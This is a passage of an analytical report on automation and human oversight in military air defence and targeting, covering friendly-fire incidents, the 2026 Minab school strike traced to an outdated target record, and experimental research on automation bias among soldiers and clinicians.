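If the account is right, the failed link should have been harmless, because the rule was not to launch without an answer. But the wrong direction made the threat look real, and fear of an attack made waiting seem dangerous. The launcher's mobility gave it some protection but meant that it had to be realigned after it moved. A machine could check the alignment after every move and block a launch until it was correct. This would automate more of the equipment check and give a frightened operator less freedom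 to fire, but it would also leave the crew defenceless if the check failed during a real attack.

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg uses a later version of the combat system that Vincennes had. This time the equipment did produce the faulty data, and much of the crew did not know it was faulty.

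The strike group had attacked targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg's staff believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The system marked the two jets as "unknown", and the crew then identified them as anti-ship missiles.

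The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks in several ways, including leaving old replies on the screen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watchstanders on duty did not know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. Four sources of information that should have backed one another up were all impaired within a few hours.

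The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The second missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed that the supposed missile was marked as a friendly track. Even so, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so a quick order might have prevented the second. The crew that fired the missiles had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

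The Navy's investigators blamed the captain's decision, calling it wrong given all the information available to him, but also described failures at many levels. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's attack. The captain was surprised to learn that jets from the strike mission had switched to air defence, and told his superiors he was worried.

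U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and crew members who did not challenge one another forcefully enough. The summary leaves out IFF and Link 16. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships as well, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Better training would help a crew notice that identification had failed, but they would notice sooner if the system displayed the failure prominently.

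### Friendly fire in the Iran war

Two confirmed cases from the 2026 war with Iran are less useful as evidence about automation. On the morning of 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. A US Central Command statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. That wording suggested ground-launched missiles.

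But unnamed officials soon suggested that a fighter was responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles, soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwait's airspace. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former American fighter pilot said the survival of all six aircrew suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He found the incident "perplexing", because a pilot should first try IFF and then identify the other aircraft by sight. Iranian pilots, who had an obvious reason to take credit, later claimed on state television that their raid on an American base had caused the confusion, according to Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

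On 4 December a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, following several Iranian drone and missile threats. Two days later CENTCOM made a preliminary finding that the loss was due to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16, and it is not yet known whether a display, an identification friend or foe (IFF) failure or a pilot's judgement was to blame.

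### More automation or less?

Investigators study disasters much more closely than the many times a crew correctly fired or held fire, so these disasters cannot show how often automated air defence fails, or whether crews with less automation would fail more often. They are better evidence about which part of the work needed to change.

In most of these cases, more automation would have helped with checking the equipment and sharing information, but the case for automating the decision to fire is much weaker. The two kinds of automation can conflict, because another check takes time and can fail during a real attack. The last column of the table gives a judgement about each case, not a finding by its investigators.

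| Case | Main fault | What the crew could see | Time available | Would more or less automation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread the aircraft's height and identity | Correct height, but only as a number on a small display | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | More help in showing climb or descent; automatic firing might have had the same result |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error misplaced the range gate | No confirmed Scud to fire at | Seconds in flight; two weeks after the Israeli data arrived | More: a running-time warning or automatic clock correction |
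| Black Hawks, 1994 | Controllers did not pass on what they knew; pilots misidentified the helicopters | Unknown radar contacts, then a brief look from too far away | About 8 minutes | More automatic sharing of friendly positions |
| Patriots, 2003 | Wrong classification, poor IFF and weak links | A missile icon and, for the Tornado, no IFF answer | About a minute for the Tornado | Less in deciding to fire, more in sharing tracks |
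| PS752, 2020 | Misaligned radar and a failed link | An aircraft apparently approaching Tehran | About 45 seconds, by Iran's account | More: an alignment check that could block a launch |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and Link 16, poor coordination | Friendly jets marked as unknown, then as missiles | About a minute between launches | More warning of failed equipment; automatic firing on the same data would not have helped |
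| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Mistaken identification, cause unclear | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | "Incorrect targeting", cause unclear | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

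## How did an outdated record lead to the strike on a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the US military struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The military had had about seven years to catch the error that led to the strike, while the crews in the air-defence cases had minutes or less. Most of the public evidence about the strike comes from satellite images, witnesses and unnamed officials.

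### The school and the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. A fence was put up to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. These changes were not hidden from the public. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of photographs of pupils on the school's website.

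Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning, and staff at the school telephoned parents to fetch their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The strike on the school probably came closer to 11:20 than to 10:45, the time a provincial governor gave. A father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. Munitions experts who watched a video of the attack identified the missile striking a building near the school as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships.

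At least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy beside it, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war. Other accounts put the number at three. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher moved some pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that part of the building.

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. Iranian state media reported around 150 dead the day after the strike and 168 soon afterwards. By 11 March Iranian authorities were reporting at least 175, and in July CNN, citing state media, reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, which included 120 pupils and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Its count is the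 best supported because its researchers checked names against independent sources, but it is a minimum. In early July the group gave a range of 157 to 168. News reports often call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but it taught boys and girls on separate floors, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

### A note outside the database

An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, explains that the analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody changed its entry. US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review could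 have made the entry look more trustworthy, because an officer who sees a recent review date has less reason to ask how old the underlying evidence is.

The database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, which is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, according to The Decoder. Outdated target data was a familiar problem, since some of the data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

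Each entry has an organisation responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for Minab the responsible organisation was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. If the two organisations were also unsure which of them was responsible, each could have assumed that the other was checking the entry, much as two headquarters did in 1967, when neither moved USS Liberty away from the Egyptian coast.

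Officials' descriptions of the outdated entry differed. One person told the Post that the building had been on the list as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The preliminary military inquiry found that the DIA's data still treated the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from that data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*.

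The imagery used to identify the target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been standing for at least three years, and the play area for two. If the reported age is right, even the outdated pictures showed a school, so their age cannot fully explain the mistake. An analyst who looked at them without the old label might have recognised the school. The label was older than the pictures, and people apparently kept interpreting the pictures according to it.

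### Warnings and an optional check

Both databases, MIDB and MARS, clearly showed that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it, according to a CNN report of 7 July relayed by Yuan (2026) in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (roughly, "Sources: US struck Iranian girls' school because commanders ignored warnings of outdated intelligence"). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared inside the software in which staff prepare targets. CNN's sources said senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency".

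Those sources described heavy pressure from the top of the Pentagon to produce targets before the war and in its first weeks. Analysts therefore started by updating the entries for the most urgent targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. That order was reasonable, but it was a mistake to strike the less urgent targets before anyone had checked their entries. Some of those entries were ten years old, and a strike on a building that has stood for decades can usually be delayed by a day.

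Under US procedure, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Vetting is an optional additional step that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. Three people who know the process told the *Post* that older targets may not have gone through it again.

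Under the US targeting manual, officers must use current data and examine all the available intelligence rather than accept a label inherited from an old entry, according to Just Security. Verification was therefore compulsory, although the procedure best suited to it was optional.

The United States had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March. If comparing old and new images of each took half an hour, checking all of them would have taken 2,750 hours, or about a week's work for 50 analysts. The half-hour is an assumption, and a careful check involves more than images. Many of the targets were also mobile or came up after the war began, and the analysts had other work. Still, the estimate suggests that verification would have taken days if made a priority, and was within the means of a military that had been planning for war with Iran for decades.

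Several people had to approve the strike, but their agreement gave little protection because they all relied on one record, which made this a common-cause failure. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will conclude that it is a lawful target, and a commander who reads the same entry and the lawyer's approval will probably agree, though neither has checked the building. A check against a different source, such as a recent photograph or the school's own website, would have been the most likely to catch the error.

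The no-strike list, which contains hospitals, schools and other protected sites, should have been such a source. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The cuts removed a chance to catch the error but did not cause it. The analyst's note was already three years old when Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the centre, and nobody has shown that the staff would have checked the Minab record by February 2026. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

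### Was AI to blame?

Officials and journalists have given different accounts since March of how the strike happened. On 11 March the Post reported that the Maven Smart System had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The report did not establish that Maven had suggested the school. A former senior defence official warned against assuming that it had. He said the United States had kept lists of Iranian targets for decades, and he would have been surprised if the building had not already been on one.

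A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare far more images than people can, and an ordinary internet search would have turned up the school. At the time, the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck buildings it had listed long before.

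Defense One (2026) drew a different conclusion in the same month, arguing that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. On this view, the software matters even if it did not contribute to the wrong label, because staff who can prepare a thousand strikes in a day will get through old target entries much faster than staff who can prepare a hundred, and will have less time to check each one.

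In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review of the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the review, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) also covered the findings. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration and PressTV belongs to the Iranian state, so both had reasons to choose the most damaging reading. Erfan's headline overstates the findings, which list AI as one of several causes.

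The accounts from March and September conflict less than the headlines suggest. People did not correct the record, and software may then have helped turn it into a strike without anyone checking it again. Just Security anticipated this when it wrote that AI might not have created the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package". An old entry looks freshly analysed when it appears in a ranked list with precise coordinates and a suggested weapon, but the ranking is not evidence that the entry is true.

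The September findings deserve more weight on what happened because the investigators interviewed people involved in the strike. Many of Albergotti's sources were describing how the process normally works, and his article often describes what reviewers "would have" done. But "overreliance" is vague. It could mean that officers accepted a recommendation from Maven without checking it (automation bias), which would be a problem with how people use the display. Or it could mean that commanders had assigned too few analysts because they expected software to do the work, which would be a problem with how the Pentagon staffs its headquarters.

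This mistake can also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. With software, a headquarters can act on more old records before somebody notices that one is wrong.

### What better software could fix

Some targeting experts think the remedy is more automation. According to The Decoder, they want to connect the separate databases and have software compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps, flagging anything odd for a person to review. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents that The Decoder regards as a move in this direction.

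A made-up example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries and 100 of them are wrong. A program that catches 90 percent of the wrong entries and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the correct ones would flag 90 wrong entries and 495 correct ones. Analysts would have 585 entries to examine instead of 10,000. Ten wrong entries would still get through, and officers might trust those more than before because the program had not flagged them.

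The program would probably have flagged the school in Minab, since the school had a website and a visible playground. But the organisation responsible for a flagged entry still has to examine the evidence and change the official record. Until it does, anyone who uses the database will get the old label. Maven could show that a building's label was in doubt while MIDB still listed the building as part of a naval base.

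CNN's report gives another reason for caution, because commanders bypassed the warnings they already had. Those warnings were general. If every Iranian entry carries a notice that it needs updating, the notice does not help an officer tell the school from a real barracks. A flag that showed a recent photograph of children in the yard would be much harder to ignore. It would be harder still if the software refused to release coordinates until a named person had dealt with the flag, although commanders in a hurry would want a way around that rule too.

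A direct link from the analyst's tool to the target database might have been enough in this case, without any AI. But the link would also let mistaken notes into the official record, so someone would have to check them. In Leveson's terms, the analyst's correction was feedback that never reached the people who controlled the record.

### An investigation without a public report

President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

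The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. In the first two, staff check whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. For the Minab strike, they finished these within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for a strike of such importance. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use it to avoid a similar mistake.

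A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the DIA and Central Command may both have contributed to the error and should not investigate themselves. That is a good reason to put someone else in charge, but it does not explain why officers planning new strikes could not see the results. CNN's sources described a motive like the self-interest that Sagan blamed for poor learning from nuclear near-accidents. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had infuriated the White House by contradicting Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth's Pentagon later dismissed the DIA's director.

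The general who led the independent investigation reportedly gave Central Command a first version of the report in April. In July, members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had said the report would come out when the time was right, and Trump said he doubted there could be a conclusive one. The Pentagon still had not released the review when Bloomberg described it in September. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

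The delay also matters legally. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In March, Just Security doubted that the strike was a war crime under international law, because war crimes generally require intent. It also thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label. The warnings that CNN reported in July came closer to meeting that condition, but they concerned Iranian records in general, not the school. Just Security considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because it would not require proof of intent. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person neglected a duty to check or update the record.

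Much of the evidence about the strike remains secret. In July, Kaine asked Hegseth what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why the school stayed on the target list for years after an analyst reported doubts about it. The unpublished evidence also covers who approved the strike, whether anyone requested vetting, and whether the officers using Maven could see how old the school's entry was.

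## Do human operators catch the errors of automated systems?

Officials who reviewed the Minab strike listed overreliance on AI among its causes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. They studied it first in aviation and later in medicine. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an officer doesn't look for a school next to a target because the software hasn't marked one.

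People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an automated recommendation they should have trusted. A crew that dismisses a correct missile warning, for example, can lose its ship. An officer who accepts a recommendation in five seconds may be right to trust it. To tell either bias from good judgement, a researcher has to know how accurate the system is and what other information the person had.

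### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the best-known explanation of why people supervise machines badly. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

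An operator who takes over from the automatic system in a plant needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, but she will probably have less, because skills fade without use. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work themselves, which their successors would never acquire. The same could happen to imagery analysts. Someone who has spent years identifying vehicles in satellite pictures may notice when a label looks wrong, but a recruit who has only ever confirmed the software's labels has had much less practice at identifying vehicles.

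Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer uses more information than a person can and applies more exact rules, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

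An officer who approves targets has a different problem from a bored plant operator, because recommendations keep arriving. A closer comparison is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes it in a commentary for Military Times. The machine often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators had to press P to proceed. Some did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually without consequence. They also pressed P when the software malfunctioned, and there were six overdoses, three of them fatal. Dickerson concludes that it is "a design failure" to give someone no job except signing off on what the machine does. The Therac-25 supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because its operators had no way to tell a meaningless stop from a dangerous one.

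Bainbridge suggested keeping the automation but letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She also thought automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. The last irony she described was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

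In an experiment, unlike in most wars, researchers know which advice was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds.

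After answering, most participants got a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether the suggestion was right. Some rounds included no advice.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the figures measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly, so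 there is also little data on people at the top of the scale.

People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, so they were not simply deferring to machines. They preferred the algorithm only when the adviser was still in testing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

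| Result | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
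| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The predicted chances are about twice the raw shares because the advice was wrong in only about half the rounds. The predictions come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets made only 20 such errors in all.

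The cadets were also better calibrated, meaning that their trust varied more with what they had been told about the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public's responses hardly differed. Knowing how well the adviser had been tested didn't help in this experiment, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. It would help in a headquarters only if the tests were honest and their conditions resembled those of the current war.

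It isn't clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest the cadets' training, which includes a good deal about AI, as the reason, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Selection, motivation or military training in general could also explain the result.

The 44 and 45 percent figures, which Kahn and colleagues label algorithm aversion, are weak evidence that people reject good advice. The paper reports counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 percent of them, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The count therefore seems to include people who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and had nothing to change. Kahn and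 colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

Half the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, and their reward was a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The cadets were not tired or frightened, no commander was waiting for their answers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Combat could make people rely on the software more or distrust it more, and the survey cannot show which. Ten rounds are also too few for anyone to grow complacent, particularly when half the advice is wrong. The experiment tested only errors of commission. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people started using chatbots in between. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said that the cadets' training was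 "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### The trouble with a system that is usually right

Complacency matters because armed forces will mostly field systems that are usually right. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, probably because checking a reliable system rarely reveals an error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people also catch the fewest errors when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Both conditions are common in a wartime headquarters.

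Much of this evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The radiologists were doing their own job, yet bad advice misled them far more often than it misled the cadets. But the researchers planted the errors, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead anyone.

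Experience seems to help, though more in some settings than others. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of doctors and students diagnosing ear infections, found no automation bias among those with at least 11 years of clinical work. However, doctors with that much experience today learned mostly without AI, and Bainbridge asked what would happen to the next generation.

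How people feel about their decisions is a poor guide to whether they are checking an automated system enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less taxing with the AI, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The extra confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases.

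Making software more accurate can increase or reduce the number of errors that get past human review, depending on how carefully operators keep checking. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If operators catch 80 percent of the errors, 20 get through. A better version makes only 50 errors, but operators check less carefully and catch 30 percent, so 35 get through. If the next version makes ten errors and operators still catch 30 percent, seven get through. These figures are invented, but they show why a military should measure the errors that remain after human review as well as the accuracy of the software.

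People who use decision support often do better overall despite the bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people reading X-ray images, found that AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26 percent of the time. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy more, by 9.6 points, while correct feedback raised it by 13.0, so the AI would have to be right more than about 42 percent of the time to help them on average.

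This sum gives all errors equal weight, but in a planned strike a wrong approval is usually worse than a missed target, while on a ship under missile attack a missed target may be worse. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Similarly, results from hospitals may not apply to every military task. Reading mammograms is fairly similar to checking labels on satellite images, but less like choosing between plans of attack.

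Studies differ on how well automation bias can be reduced. Goddard and colleagues' review of clinical studies, summarised in Ethics and Psychology (2026), found that several things reduce it, including training, making users accountable, showing how confident the software is, and giving people information instead of a recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that the remedies tested so far have had little success. In that paper's experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but participants also acted on wrong alerts and missed errors that triggered no alert. In a related experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people with decision support spent less of their time looking at the information they needed to check a prescription. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. Telling busy people to be vigilant probably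 won't change this much if checking remains slow.

### Soldiers who prefer a human analyst

The largest recent experimental study of military personnel found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study plan in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* was for participants to assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

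In an experiment, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when they expected many civilian casualties or other heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp AI targets until it sounds like established fact, without testing it. It also says that the experiment is a single study with clear limits.

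The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to anything a computer recommends. It doesn't show whether they would catch the computer's errors, because a lower approval rate can mean that people rejected bad targets, good ones or both. Participants might also have trusted the human officers too much. If more detail makes people more willing to approve a recommendation, the detail helps only when the recommendation is sound. A convincing summary of seven-year-old pictures would have made the Minab school look like a better target.

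We also learn little about habit from the experiment. An officer may hesitate over the first AI recommendation they see in a study, but stop hesitating after 500 that seemed fine. Israeli intelligence officers described something like this in the disputed reports about Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that analysts had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an analyst who followed the rules carefully could still have approved many wrong names.

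American officers are wary too. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most have served for decades, and the military will choose its generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, such as the system's purpose, its precision and the degree of human control, to see which affected trust.

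Precision had one of the clearest effects on the officers' trust in AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports that average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for a moderately precise system and 0.70 for one with maximum precision. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control over it and when it was regulated internationally. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article about the survey, reports that the officers generally doubted the merits of working in partnership with AI.

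These answers are about hypothetical systems, and what officers say about trust may differ from what they do. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warns that officers can approve these technologies even when they distrust them. This behaviour differs from both automation bias and algorithm aversion. An officer can think a system is unreliable and still approve its use because superiors expect it, the alternative seems worse or everyone else is using it.

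If officers trust a system more as it becomes more precise, and people check trusted systems less, officers will check the most precise systems least. No published experiment has tested whether this happens among officers who use Maven every day.

### One target every four minutes?

People who doubt that anyone can check AI recommendations properly often point to the pace of the Iran war. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

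That is the interval between targets, and it is easy to mistake for the time someone spent reviewing each one. A car factory may finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. Many people review targets at once, and the United States had prepared many of its Iranian targets long before the war. The average time for a review depends on how many people do the work:

time per review = (reviewers × hours each spends reviewing per day) / (candidate targets per day × reviews per candidate)

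Approving 13,000 targets in 38 days means approving about 342 a day, and the time available to review each one depends on staffing. The staffing figures here are invented. If 60 people each spend six hours a day on reviews and reject a third of the candidates, they must review 513 a day to approve 342, which allows about 42 minutes per candidate. If three people must review each candidate separately, each review can last 14 minutes. With six reviewers instead of 60, and still three reviews per candidate, each can last 84 seconds.

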